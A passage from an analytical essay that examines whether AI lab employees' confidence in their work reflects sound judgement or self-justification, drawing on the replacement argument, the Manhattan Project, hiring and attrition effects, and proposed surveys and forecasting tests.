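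In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman found that a norm against harmful trades restrained few people when others could make those trades instead. They set up markets with five buyers and five sellers, in which every trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 to UNICEF for measles vaccines. In some markets, each trader could make only a limited number of trades, so anyone who abstained prevented some of the harm. In others, any trader could take over all the trades that someone else refused. The last few trades earned the buyer and seller €0.20 between them. In the markets with limits, 16% or 32% of participants tried to make these trades, depending on the limit, compared with 83% in the markets where others could take over.

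The participants' moral views were about the same in all these markets. On average they rated cancelling a donation for €1 as somewhat inappropriate or worse, but most of them still traded. Ziegler and colleagues also showed some traders figures from an earlier session in which many people had traded, and showed others figures from a session in which few had. The traders who saw the higher figures expected more trading by others and traded more themselves, so their expectations were at least part of the reason they traded.

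The difference between the two sets of results may come from the strength of the norms or the pull of a busy market. Either way, the excuse should meet little resistance at AI labs. Chemists who join a nerve gas programme know that most of their profession would condemn them. No comparable norm exists against training a larger AI model, and an employee's colleagues mostly approve of it.

However, these participants believed that others would kill the mice or cancel the donations, and they were mostly right, so they weren't deceiving themselves. The experiments show that people act on the replacement argument when it is true, sometimes against their own moral judgement. Andrew Fastow, the Enron finance chief who went to prison for his part in the company's fraud, said that Enron would have replaced him if he had refused, but that this didn't excuse him. Using the argument is self-justification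 only when a person's stake changes what she believes about her rivals or herself.

### The race with Germany

The scientists who built the first atomic bomb had about the strongest possible version of the replacement argument. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, Germany had some of the best physicists in the world, and a bomb in Hitler's hands would have been far worse than one in Roosevelt's. In the formula, rB − rA was very large.

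Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos in 1944. According to Digital Commonwealth's record of an interview with him, he was convinced the Allies needed the bomb to deter Hitler from using one. In *Joseph Rotblat*, a book about his life, he recalls seeing from the beginning that this reason did not really justify his being there. But he couldn't be sure that the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut, so he kept working, unhappily. When he learned towards the end of 1944 that Germany had given up its bomb project long before, he resigned and went back to England.

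American officials nearly stopped him from leaving and told him not to discuss his reasons with anyone. His colleagues therefore lost the chance to hear from someone who had noticed that the original argument no longer applied.

In a 1985 essay about leaving the Manhattan Project, Rotblat recalled the reasons he had heard from scientists who stayed. The most common was scientific curiosity about whether the bomb would work, and these scientists thought the debate about using it could wait until after the test. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and meant to make sure afterwards that nobody used it again. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared that leaving would harm their careers. Most, in his view, had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how their work would be used.

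At least one of these reasons was serious. The war in the Pacific was still killing huge numbers of people, and a scientist who had thought it through could have decided to stay because of that. Some at Los Alamos also argued that the world needed to learn about the weapon before settling the terms of the peace. A new reason isn't a sign of bad faith if someone has examined it as carefully as the old one.

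Richard Feynman said in a 1981 BBC interview that he had joined the Manhattan Project because of the danger from Germany, and that when Germany surrendered it didn't occur to him to reconsider. He thought he had gone wrong morally by not remembering his reason for joining. Robert Wilson, who led the experimental physicists and had leaned towards pacifism before the war, said in the documentary *The Day After Trinity* that he wished he had thought of leaving after Germany's defeat, but that nobody around him had raised the idea.

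The scientists at Los Alamos had joined the Manhattan Project because they feared Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, but they kept working and tested their first bomb ten weeks later. By then they no longer needed the argument about Germany to keep going, because they had spent years on the project, they were close to finishing, and their friends were all still working on it.

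The race with Germany was also less close than they had feared. Their mistake was understandable, since Germany kept its work secret and underestimating Hitler could have been fatal. AI companies know much more about one another, because they sell their models and hire one another's staff. But they can't easily observe how careful a competitor is being with a model it hasn't released, and the replacement argument depends on this.

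### China and the other labs

Executives at all the best-known labs have given a version of this argument since the start of 2025. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that it isn't realistic to stop AI or even slow it substantially. He argued that if one company doesn't build it, others will do so nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going.

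Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told the White House in March 2025 that America's lead over China was narrow and shrinking, and that AI built on democratic principles had to prevail over the Chinese Communist Party's version. A month earlier, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika of Google wrote that democracies should lead in AI. Google published their post when it dropped its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. In January 2025, after the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that the world's standard for freely available models should be American.

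Elon Musk of xAI gave the plainest form of the argument. In June 2025 he told an audience of young engineers that fear of making the *Terminator* films come true had held him back for a while. He said he then concluded that AI was coming with or without him, and that he would rather take part than watch.

Amodei has made the best case for taking China seriously. He would deny Chinese companies advanced chips and the machines that make them, which would give democracies a few years' lead, and he would have democracies use some of that time to build AI more carefully. The bare argument that someone worse would build it includes no such use for the lead. A government that rules without elections or a free press could also use AI to entrench itself permanently, and could more easily hide an accident. If all American labs stopped without an agreement that bound China, they would give up most of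 their influence over how the technology develops.

China's continued AI development is a good argument against all the American labs stopping, but a much weaker argument for any particular one continuing. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI and Google would be better placed than any Chinese lab to take over its customers and researchers. An Anthropic employee who cites China therefore has to show that the United States would lose its lead without her company, or else argue that OpenAI and Google are less careful. People easily switch between these arguments, partly because it's more comfortable to compare oneself with a dictatorship than with former colleagues.

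The argument also depends on which danger worries the employee most. The builder's values matter a great deal if the main worry is misuse, but less if it is that nobody will be able to control AI, because a superintelligence that escapes from a democracy is about as bad as one that escapes from a dictatorship. An employee who agrees with Hubinger that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence should think rB and rA are closer together than she would if her lab had one. Very frightened staff therefore have a weaker replacement argument than moderately frightened staff, unless they expect their lab to find a solution that its rivals would miss or ignore.

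A company can cite a dangerous rival to justify almost any step that speeds up its work. In his letter, Lehane used competition with China to argue that American companies should be free to train their models on copyrighted work. Whether or not that is good policy, it would have saved OpenAI a lot of money and trouble.

When asked at Davos in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every other company and country also paused, Hassabis said he thought he would. The race was his reason for continuing, and he accepted that its end would be a reason to stop, as one would hope if he held that reason sincerely. Amodei's essays on pacing the frontier also propose that the labs slow down together.

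### How rivals should look from inside a lab

If staff use the replacement argument to justify themselves, we would expect them to judge their competitors too harshly. Experimental evidence supports a milder version of this. In *Conveniently Upset* (Di Tella, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2015), people divided tokens with a partner who could secretly take a side payment that made everyone's tokens worth less. People who were able to take more of their partner's tokens were more likely to believe that the partner had taken the payment, even when they could win a prize for accuracy.

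In *On Self-Serving Strategic Beliefs*, Ging-Jehli, Schneider and Weber (2019) repeated the experiment and also asked observers with nothing to gain how the partners would behave. The people with most to gain from a low opinion of their partner were no more cynical than the observers, and their predictions were about right, so their low opinion was not a self-serving distortion. Those with little to gain were too trusting. The researchers also designed their own game and again found no difference in beliefs between players who could excuse their greed by expecting the worst and observers who couldn't.

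Hearing the excuse from someone else may itself change what people choose and what they believe about others. Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, surveyed 2,369 people in Germany about choices such as flying or taking the train, with real money and real carbon savings at stake. Some read that the plane would fly anyway and that someone else might take the seat. In preliminary results, they made more polluting choices than people who had not read this. They also expected more of the population to choose selfishly, though the text had told them hardly anything about what other people do. Similarly, a new employee who keeps hearing that competitors will build whatever her lab doesn't may come to think worse of those competitors.

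We should therefore expect lab staff to judge their rivals more harshly than people with less at stake do, though they won't necessarily be wrong. The larger error may be in how they see their own company. Google employees who bet in the company's internal markets were too optimistic about Google, and in the formula an overly kind view of A distorts the result exactly as much as an overly harsh view of B. To test for this bias, a researcher could ask staff at several labs, and independent evaluators who have studied all of them, to rate every lab's safety practices. If the staff agree with the evaluators about every lab except their own, the bias is in rA. It should be largest for things that nobody outside can check, such as whether the leadership would stop in an emergency.

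The other expectation, drawn from Los Alamos, is that the justification will outlast the rival it started with. The history of the labs gives some support for this. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. They founded OpenAI that year. People who had become worried about OpenAI left to found Anthropic, and Musk, who had also fallen out with OpenAI, founded xAI in 2023. Each company could cite a competitor it distrusted, while adding to the competition the others could cite. Ten years after Altman's email, the rival that OpenAI named to the White House was China.

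Chinese labs did become serious competitors in those ten years, and OpenAI would have been foolish to ignore them. But if people's confidence in the argument depended on the threat from a rival, we would expect some of them to become less confident occasionally, when a rival turned out to be careful, fell behind or agreed to limits. If that never happens, and they always find a new rival to cite, they probably wanted to keep building before they had the argument.

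An employee who says she works at her lab because of China could write down now what news from China would make her leave, such as a treaty that inspectors could verify. Rotblat had a similar condition in mind about Germany when he worked on the atomic bomb, and he left within months of learning it had been met. Most lab staff will probably find this harder than they expect, and if such a treaty is ever signed, most of those who cited China will probably stay and give another reason.

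## Do the labs change minds or hire people who already agree?

Shares, a sense of mission and talk of rivals can all bias an employee's judgement once she has the job. But a lab that hired only people who already approved of it would also be full of sincere believers, even if it had never changed anyone's mind. So if an employee goes on working after a treaty with China and gives a new reason for it, she may have picked up that reason at the lab or already held it when she applied.

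The organisational psychologist Benjamin Schneider described in 1987 how an organisation's staff grow more alike over time. People apply to places that seem to suit them (attraction), the organisation hires the applicants who fit (selection), and those who turn out not to fit leave (attrition). Schneider thought his colleagues attributed too much of people's behaviour at work to their circumstances and too little to who they were. He also expected such organisations to have difficulty changing, presumably because most of the staff like the place as it is.

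Early evidence for the first step was weak. In *Do People Make the Place?*, Bretz, Ash and Dreher gave each subject job offers from two organisations and asked which was more attractive. People who preferred one organisation differed from those who preferred the other in their need for achievement, but not in any other need the researchers measured. Sorting may well be stronger at AI labs, because most applicants will have heard that some people think the labs shouldn't exist.

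### How honest mistakes can fill a lab

Sorting can produce a staff who are all wrong in the same direction even if every candidate reasons fairly. The idea comes from *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), which considers several unselfish people who could each take a step that affects everyone, and who each take it only if they think it would do good. Their errors are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic, but the step still happens too often because the person who most overrates it goes ahead. Similarly, the winner of an auction may well have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less (Armstrong, 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*).

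Suppose that joining a certain lab does slight harm, with a true value to the world of −1 on some scale. A thousand candidates each estimate that value honestly, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 2, and join if their estimate is above zero. A candidate joins only if she overrates the job by more than 1, which is half a standard deviation, and about 31% do. Their average estimate is

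−1 + 2 × (0.352 / 0.309) ≈ +1.3,

where 0.352 is the height of the standard bell curve half a standard deviation above its middle, and 0.309 is the share of the curve beyond that point.

Attrition can then keep the staff convinced. Suppose that after a year each employee makes a second estimate, independent of the first and just as good, and leaves if the average of the two is below zero:

| | People | Average estimate |
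|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 1,000 | −1.0 |
| Stay away | 691 | −2.0 |
| Join | 309 | +1.3 |
| Leave after a year | about 140 | −0.8 |
| Remain after a year | about 170 | +1.0 |

If all 309 had stayed, their average opinion would have dropped to about +0.1. Instead, almost half left, and those who stayed are nearly as confident as the original group was. Everyone still at the lab thinks the job does good, and nobody has deceived herself. To get the right answer, you would have to ask the whole thousand, most of whom never worked there, rather than just the people at the lab.

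If the true value were +1, about 69% would join, and their average estimate would be +2.0. They would be right to join but would overestimate the value. Unanimous approval inside a lab is therefore poor evidence either way. Real candidates also read the same essays and talk to one another, so they share many of their errors, and even the average estimate of all thousand candidates could be wrong.

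Bostrom and colleagues were mainly interested in steps that happen if even one person decides to act, so their analysis fits founding a lab better than joining one. If ten groups could each start a lab, with the same true value and spread of errors, the chance that at least one would go ahead would be more than 97%. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should demand a higher estimate before acting. In one version of their model, a lone decision-maker should act on any estimate above zero, but each of four should act only on an estimate above 1. Such caution would also prevent some good ventures. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, notes that they concede history doesn't clearly support their advice.

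### Who takes work that others refuse?

People differ in how much they mind doing harm, as well as in what they think is harmful. *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (Florian Schneider, Fanny Brun and Roberto Weber, 2024) tested whether aversion to doing harm affects who takes objectionable jobs. First, 240 people in Zurich played a dice game in which they could earn more by lying, at the expense of another player and a children's charity. The same people then competed for work over 15 rounds. In some markets, the job was to give a client false advice that would probably cost the client money and deprive a UNICEF fund of one child's malaria treatment. In others, the advice was honest.

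Almost everyone wanted the job when it was harmless. When it was harmful, participants who had lied for gain in the dice game asked for it 91% of the time, compared with 62% for the others. More than a fifth of the others never asked for the harmful job at any wage, compared with 4% of the liars. The harmless job paid about 3 Swiss francs per round, and the harmful one ended up paying roughly 1.50 to 3 francs more.

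These people could prevent some of the harm by refusing. In a second experiment, the 354 participants couldn't, because the researchers made sure that someone would fill each of the four jobs in every round. This made the replacement argument true by design. The harmful job involved spreading a false statement about gun violence and moving donations from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association. Anyone who took it could pay 0.20 francs to move less money. Someone who cared only about results should therefore have wanted the job as much as anyone, to limit the damage. Yet the more scrupulous participants asked for it 79% of the time, compared with 97% for the rest, and wanted more pay. One participant gave up substantial earnings and walked out, knowing this would make no difference to the donations.

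By staying away, the scrupulous people if anything made the outcome worse. When they were hired, they paid for the more generous option 40% of the time across the harmful job and a beneficial version of it, compared with 16% for the others. This supports the argument some lab employees make that someone less careful would take their place. But the people who took the harmful job still paid to limit the harm about 34% of the time, twice as often as people in the beneficial job paid to do extra good. The harmful job's higher wages may partly explain this, since people were more generous when they earned more.

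Hardly any of the experiment's participants thought it ethical to move money to the National Rifle Association, whereas candidates for AI lab jobs disagree about whether the work is harmful at all. A lab can therefore lose scrupulous people who think the work is wrong and gain equally scrupulous people who think it is a duty. High pay doesn't show which group is larger. In Swiss wage data, Schneider and colleagues found that industries the public rated one standard deviation more immoral paid about 7% to 15% more, but AI researchers would be highly paid even if everyone admired the labs.

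### How the labs sort people

OpenAI has twice lost a large group of people who worried about safety. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021. In 2024 more safety staff resigned, some of them very senior, after losing confidence in the leadership's commitment to safety. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, joined Anthropic within weeks.

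Departures like these can change what a company's staff believe on average without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 200 of a lab's 800 employees think the lab is reckless, and 150 of them resign. The share of doubters falls from 25% to less than 8%. Anyone who surveyed the staff before and after might conclude that the lab had persuaded the doubters.

The available figures cover how many employees leave, but not why. The venture capital firm SignalFire looked at people hired between 2021 and early 2023. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, 80% of those at Anthropic were still there two years later, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than from Anthropic to OpenAI.

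*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports newer figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks researchers and engineers. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 of them for every one who left, and OpenAI hired 5.7. Much of that difference comes from Anthropic's faster growth. Combining these ratios with Zeki's average growth rates since 2022 very roughly suggests that Anthropic loses 7 people a year for every 100 it starts the year with, and OpenAI about 21. By the third quarter of 2026, DeepMind was hiring only about two for every one who left, down from 12 in 2023.

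These departures are poor evidence of what employees think about safety. DeepMind's current and former staff told Nolan about large cash offers, low morale, frustration at Google's place in the race and the appeal of shares in rivals that had not yet gone public. Lilian Weng, who once led safety work at OpenAI, left to co-found the startup Thinking Machines. She left that company in the summer of 2026, citing her health and a wish for a more focused job. Days later, news broke that she was returning to OpenAI to work on AI that improves AI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

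Anthropic is unusually open about selection. Nick Lewis, who runs its sales recruiting, says in SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025) that every candidate for every role has a culture interview, and that the company will turn away even top talent who don't share its mission. Employees can conduct interviews after 30 days and some training, so new hires soon help screen other candidates.

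Interviews probably change some minds as well, because a candidate who expects questions about the mission will spend the previous evening thinking of reasons to believe in it. The students at the debating tournaments did much the same for 15 minutes, and their beliefs shifted.

Selection by mission may be weakening as the labs grow. SignalFire (2026) found that the labs' mix of sales, marketing and design staff now looks much like that of the big technology companies. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that half of Anthropic's employees have been there less than about nine months (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus*, 2026). According to Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026), the staff include people hoping to profit from the listing as well as true believers and effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the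 most good. Someone who came for the shares may have had no opinion about the mission, so if she believes in it two years later, she probably came to believe in it at work.

### Should a worried person join?

People who work on AI safety have argued for years about whether to take jobs at the labs. Those in favour point out that the labs have the strongest models and the most computing power, and that a safety team inside a lab can get its findings used without having to convince the company from outside. Those against reply that most jobs at a lab speed up AI development, and that even safety research can help to sell the product or make the company look more responsible than it is. An outsider can also criticise the labs more freely.

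The two sides draw opposite conclusions from the replacement argument. Supporters of joining say that whoever takes the job instead will probably care less about safety. Opponents say that a lab makes its first offer to the person it thinks will do the job best, so if the job is harmful, that person will do more harm than the runner-up. Both can be right, because a worried and talented engineer might be more careful than her replacement and also speed the lab up more. Whether she should join depends on which difference is larger.

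The debate over whether to join a lab also influences who works there. Readers who are convinced by the case against joining work elsewhere, so the people who would have been their colleagues never hear it from them.

Labs hire some of their critics. Carlsmith spent about seven years at his foundation trying to answer questions like these before he went to Anthropic. Hubinger came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first organisations to warn that AI could cause human extinction. Hiring such people brings disagreement into the company but leaves fewer independent critics. The critics who accept an offer are also presumably not the ones most opposed to the labs.

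### Noticing one's own views change

One researcher who was about to join a lab's safety team warned that such a job would probably change a person's views slowly, in ways the person might not notice and would not have endorsed beforehand. The researcher acknowledged that the new views might be closer to the truth if people at the lab understood the subject better.

Another person, discussing a possible move to Anthropic, expected that if their views resembled the company's after a year, the main reasons would be that they had wanted to work there and had talked with colleagues. They thought they were independent enough not to be swayed by the money. A critic replied that many people wrongly believe this about themselves. The critic added that even an employee who isn't swayed by money will pick up bias from her colleagues' arguments if money has biased those colleagues.

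Jay Bailey found that the pay at a frontier lab was influencing him before he had an offer. While considering a job on the lab's safety team, he promised several people close to him that he would donate whatever it paid above what he could earn elsewhere. He thought the precaution was unnecessary, but almost at once he became much less interested in the job. He lives well below his means and had not noticed that money was affecting him. Even afterwards, he could detect the effect only by comparing how the job looked with and without the extra pay.

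This is one person's account of his own mind, but it is more informative than most because he changed one thing and observed the result. It also shows that sorting and persuasion can be hard to tell apart. If Bailey had made no promise and taken the job, he would have arrived already believing in it, and a survey on his first day would have recorded that belief as a prior opinion.

Accounts by people who noticed their views change after they joined are harder to find, although Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, has described this kind of pressure from experience. The scarcity of these accounts is weak evidence of how often views change, since people can overlook the pressure, as Bailey did at first.

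### Telling sorting from persuasion

The best way to separate the two would be to ask the same people whether they think the lab's work is acceptable before they join, while they are there and after they leave:

| | If the lab mainly sorts | If the lab mainly persuades |
|---|---|---|
| Before joining | She already approves | She is undecided or doubtful |
| After two years | She approves about as much | She approves more |
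| After leaving for unrelated reasons | She still approves | She may approve less, once her pay and colleagues no longer depend on it |

The last row could also help identify what persuaded her. If she learned something true about the lab, she should still believe it after she leaves, whereas her approval should fade if her salary or her friends persuaded her.

The researchers would have to get her first answers early, ideally before she thinks of applying, because of what happened to Bailey. They would also need to follow people who applied and narrowly missed getting hired. If those people also come to approve of the lab over the same two years, the cause is probably news about AI that everyone saw. The survey would also have to track people who resign, or attrition would look like persuasion, as it did at the imaginary lab with 800 employees.

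The closest evidence comes from Google's internal betting markets, where new employees were among the most optimistic about the company and the bias shrank with experience. That looks more like optimists choosing to join or being hired, or the enthusiasm of a new job, than gradual persuasion. Lab employees lack the clear results that corrected Google's staff, so a bias they arrive with could last much longer.

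### Why senior staff might worry more

Samuel Marks's impression that Anthropic's senior staff are more worried than its junior staff counts against the idea that years at a lab dull a person's sense of danger. The difference is easier to explain by who joined when. The founding staff were already frightened of AI, while last year's recruits joined one of the most valuable companies in the world. If half the staff have been there for less than nine months, comparing senior and junior people largely means comparing those two groups. Senior staff may also know more about unreleased models, and Anthropic, which looks for concern about AI when it interviews applicants, may also promote people for it.

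People who stay at a lab for years are selected for believing that they should take part, not for what they believe about the danger. Frightened employees who decided that Anthropic was making things worse have had years to resign. Those who remain should therefore be both very frightened and fairly sure that their own work is justified, even if neither belief has changed since they arrived.

To find out whether time at the company changes either belief, a researcher would have to compare people who joined in the same year and check what each of them believed when they joined. Notes from Anthropic's culture interviews, if the company keeps them, could provide some of this information, though candidates who want the job have good reason to sound convinced.

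## How can self-justification be told apart from sound judgement?

Even if a researcher established from those interview notes that two years at Anthropic had made an employee far more confident that her work was acceptable, the work might still be acceptable. Logicians call it the genetic fallacy to judge whether a belief is true by how someone came to hold it. For example, the planet is warming even if a climate scientist chose her field because her parents were activists.

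Still, a belief's origin can matter. In *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory*, the philosopher Worsnip imagines Connor, a billionaire who sincerely believes that income tax is theft and has respectable arguments for it. Connor may be right. But motivated reasoning is common, and we would expect it to lead him to this belief whether the arguments were good or bad, so we have some reason to think he has overrated them. Worsnip thinks this reason is stronger when convenient beliefs form a pattern, as when judges with opposing politics all find that the plain meaning of the law supports their own side. Staff at competing labs who each consider their own employer the careful one form a similar pattern.

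### What a suspect origin shows

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a technical distinction about language, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. This disturbed him because his choice of university was no reason to think the distinction was sound.

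Influences of this kind partly shape almost every belief, and most are harmless. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, argues that a person should lower her confidence only if she has good reason to think the influence has led her astray, and that this reason must be independent of the belief and of the arguments for it. Vavova imagines a participant in an experiment who is convinced by data on pet therapy for elderly patients. The experimenters then tell her that they showed half the participants hidden images that biased how they read the data. She can't reply that the data were convincing and that she must therefore have been in the half that saw no such images. She has to become less confident, even if she was in that half.

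A lab employee who learns how small financial stakes biased students and auditors is in a similar position. She can't dismiss the finding by saying that her lab does reduce the danger and she was lucky to join it. But Vavova doesn't require her to prove that she is unbiased before she believes anything, since hardly anyone could meet that standard for any important belief.

Philosophers call evidence about the quality of one's own thinking higher-order evidence. *Higher-Order Evidence* (Christensen, 2010) gives the example of a doctor who makes a diagnosis and then learns that she has been awake for 36 hours. This is not new evidence about the patient, but she should recheck her reasoning. Christensen points out that such evidence affects people differently. Someone who has been slipped a drug that ruins most people's logic should doubt her answer to a puzzle, while a sober friend who knows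 all the same facts can still trust her own. Likewise, an employee's shares in a lab give her a reason to doubt her own assessment of it, but they give no such reason to an outsider who read the same documents and agreed with her. The case for a lab could therefore be sound even if its staff were poor judges of it.

Elga (2008), in *Lucky to be rational*, makes a distinction similar to the one between persuasion and sorting. He compares some influences to hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that can make a pilot reason badly while she feels confident and relaxed. A pilot who notices that she is flying high enough to be at risk should distrust her fuel calculations, because she may have broken her own rules of reasoning. An engineer has the same problem if she accepts arguments from colleagues that she would have criticised in a stranger's paper. If instead she has always believed that it is better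 to work inside a dangerous industry than to protest outside it, and reasons carefully from that belief, then on Elga's view learning that it came from her upbringing should not make her less confident.

Schoenfield (2014) argues in *Permission to Believe* that if the same evidence can support more than one rational conclusion, many worries about where a belief came from dissipate, which is also reassuring to staff. Evidence about the labs is thin enough that it could plausibly support more than one conclusion. Vavova replies that people can still violate their own standards, and Kunda's work suggests that thin evidence also makes this easier.

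Some philosophers go further and hold that only the arguments matter. If the arguments support your belief, you can keep it and count whatever inclined you towards it as good luck. Worsnip objects that people who have reasoned well and people who have fooled themselves feel the same, so both will conclude that this advice lets them keep their beliefs. The objection seems right to sceptical outsiders and to anyone who has read the experiments, but it doesn't settle how far people should lower their confidence.

 

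Yarandi (2023) argues in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* that a person has reason to investigate further in grey cases, where a belief's origin is worrying but not bad enough to justify giving the belief up. Most lab employees are probably in this position.

### How much an endorsement is worth

An outsider who hears an employee call her work acceptable can put a rough number on how much to learn from it. Suppose the outsider starts out thinking it equally likely that the work is acceptable and that it isn't. Suppose too that a person with this employee's stake would sincerely call the work acceptable 80% of the time when it is, and 60% of the time when it isn't. After hearing her endorsement, the outsider should put the chance that the work is acceptable at

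(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 57%.

The same sum for other speakers gives:

| Speaker | Endorses if the work is acceptable | Endorses if it isn't | Chance it is acceptable after she endorses it | Chance after she objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no stake | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Has a stake | 80% | 60% | 57% | 33% |
| Has a stake that decides her answer | 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |

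The percentages in this table are invented, but they show what is wrong with the genetic fallacy. However biased the speaker is, her endorsement never lowers the outsider's confidence that the work is acceptable below 50%. Showing that she is biased removes a reason to think the work is acceptable, but doesn't give a reason to think it is unacceptable.

An objection from an employee with a stake in the work is more informative than an endorsement. If the outsider starts out 50% confident that the work is acceptably safe, one objection should lower her confidence to 33%, while one endorsement should raise it only to 57%. If ten such employees judged the work independently, and seven endorsed it while three objected, her confidence should be about 48%. If all ten endorsed it, her confidence should be about 95%. But if nine of them had adopted the tenth's opinion, she should be only 57% confident,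 because their endorsements would add no evidence.

### What else could explain the pattern

The labs' mission, employees' shares, talk of a race and selection each suggest how self-justification would appear at the labs. Some of the same behaviour could have other explanations. The staff may be right that their work is acceptably safe, the labs may have hired people who already believed this, the statements may be public relations, or most employees may seldom think about it.

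| Source | Prediction | If staff are simply right | If they were only sorted by prior belief | If it is public relations | If most rarely think about it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | Staff nearly always find that the company's plan is also the safest choice | Outsiders with no stake mostly agree, and staff can name plans they judged unsafe | They judged the company's plans as kindly before joining | They give safety reasons in public and commercial ones in private | They repeat the company's wording but can't explain it |
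| Shares | Confidence in the company holds until a payout, then slips; fear of AI barely moves | Confidence follows news about the company, whatever the payout date | Confidence stays the same after the payout, though some people leave | Criticism becomes public after the payout, but confidential answers were critical all along | Answers drift from one survey to the next for no clear reason |
| Talk of a race | Staff rate their own lab higher than independent evaluators do, and cite a new rival when an old one fades | Their ratings match the evaluators', and they lose confidence when rivals become more careful | They rated the lab as highly when they applied | Executives and lobbyists cite rivals, but staff seldom do so among themselves | Staff know little about their rivals' safety work |
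| Selection | Doubters leave, and those who stay are frightened of AI but sure of their own part | Well-informed people who left for other reasons approve too | The same as the prediction, with nobody's views changing after arrival | Those who stay admit in confidence to the doubts that leavers express | People leave over pay and projects, and those who stay have no firm view |

Several of these explanations could be true at one company. A lobbyist may be reciting the company line, a founder may have believed it before the company existed, and an accountant may never have thought much about it.

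Some evidence suggests that lab staff do think about the danger. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), every participant from a frontier company had engaged seriously with the prospect of AI that improves AI, and all reported discussing it regularly at work. Academics had often given it little thought. But researchers who agree to such an interview are probably more reflective than the average employee, and people can regularly discuss a danger without asking whether they should be contributing to it.

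### Following the same people over time

If employees lose confidence in their company after their shares vest, the cause could be the payout or bad news that came at the same time. A researcher could separate the two at Anthropic, where new staff reach their six-month vesting date at different times depending on when they joined. Suppose people who reach it in March become 10 points less confident in the company that month, while people who won't reach it until June become 2 points less confident. Both groups saw the same news, so the payout probably accounts for the 8-point difference.

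This wouldn't need an enormous survey. If individual changes in confidence typically vary by about 15 points, then by a standard rule of thumb, roughly 144 people in each group would be enough to detect a difference of 5 points reliably. If half of Anthropic's staff have been there less than nine months, an average of nearly 300 people a month must have joined. Persuading employees to answer honestly would be harder. An outside body would have to hold the answers and never let the company see who gave them.

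### Forecasts made in advance

Nobody can test the claim that Anthropic makes catastrophe less likely, but staff also rely on smaller claims that can be tested, such as that the company will delay a release by at least a month for safety reasons this year, or that two rivals will adopt a safeguard within a year of its publication. Employees and outsiders could each write down a probability for twenty such events. If staff gave them an average chance of 80% and only eleven happened, staff were too optimistic. Staff know more about their company than outsiders do, so they should forecast better. If they forecast worse, and their errors always favoured the company, lack of information would be a poor explanation.

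Checking forecasts against events can also vindicate people whose claims sounded extravagant. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that most of their expert panel's forecasts implied much slower AI progress than lab leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence. As the forecast dates pass, anyone can check which group judged the pace of AI better, but a good record on that question would not show how well the leaders judge their own companies.

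Employees of AI companies also don't stand out on every forecast. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* compares them with academic economists, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median person in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and annual growth of 2.5% in the American economy. If a stake in the industry biases its employees, the bias doesn't show in their median growth forecast. Asking them about their own employers would be a better test.

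### Hiding the lab's name

Researchers could also ask staff at several labs to rate descriptions of safety measures, such as a rule for when to halt a training run. Some would read that their own lab had adopted the measure, some that a rival had, and others would see no lab named. If Anthropic's staff rated the same rule strong under Anthropic's name and weak under OpenAI's, that would look like bias. The measures would have to be invented or obscure, because staff would recognise their own lab's published rules.

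However, a lab's name can be real information, because an employee who has watched her company obey an inconvenient rule has good grounds to trust the next one. Little and Nunnari, in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, get around this problem with the principle that someone who weighs evidence correctly should reach the same final view whatever order it comes in. Half the staff could therefore see the lab's name before they read about the measure, and half only afterwards. Both halves would end up with the same information, so if those who saw their own lab's name first gave higher ratings, the name must have changed how they read the description.

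### Messages that teach nothing

People who trust their own lab may simply have started out with a high opinion of it. *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020) describes an experiment that removes the influence of such prior beliefs. About 1,000 Americans answered factual questions about topics such as crime and gun laws, each giving a number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying the true answer was higher, or lower, than their number. The message came at random from a source that was always right or one that was always wrong, and they had to judge which.

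The message contained no clue about whether it was true. Someone who thinks the answer is equally likely to be above or below her number should find "higher" and "lower" equally believable. Yet participants thought a message was 9 percentage points more likely to be true when it suited their political party. They even trusted false messages that reinforced their mistakes more than true messages that corrected those mistakes. Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with new participants and got the same result.

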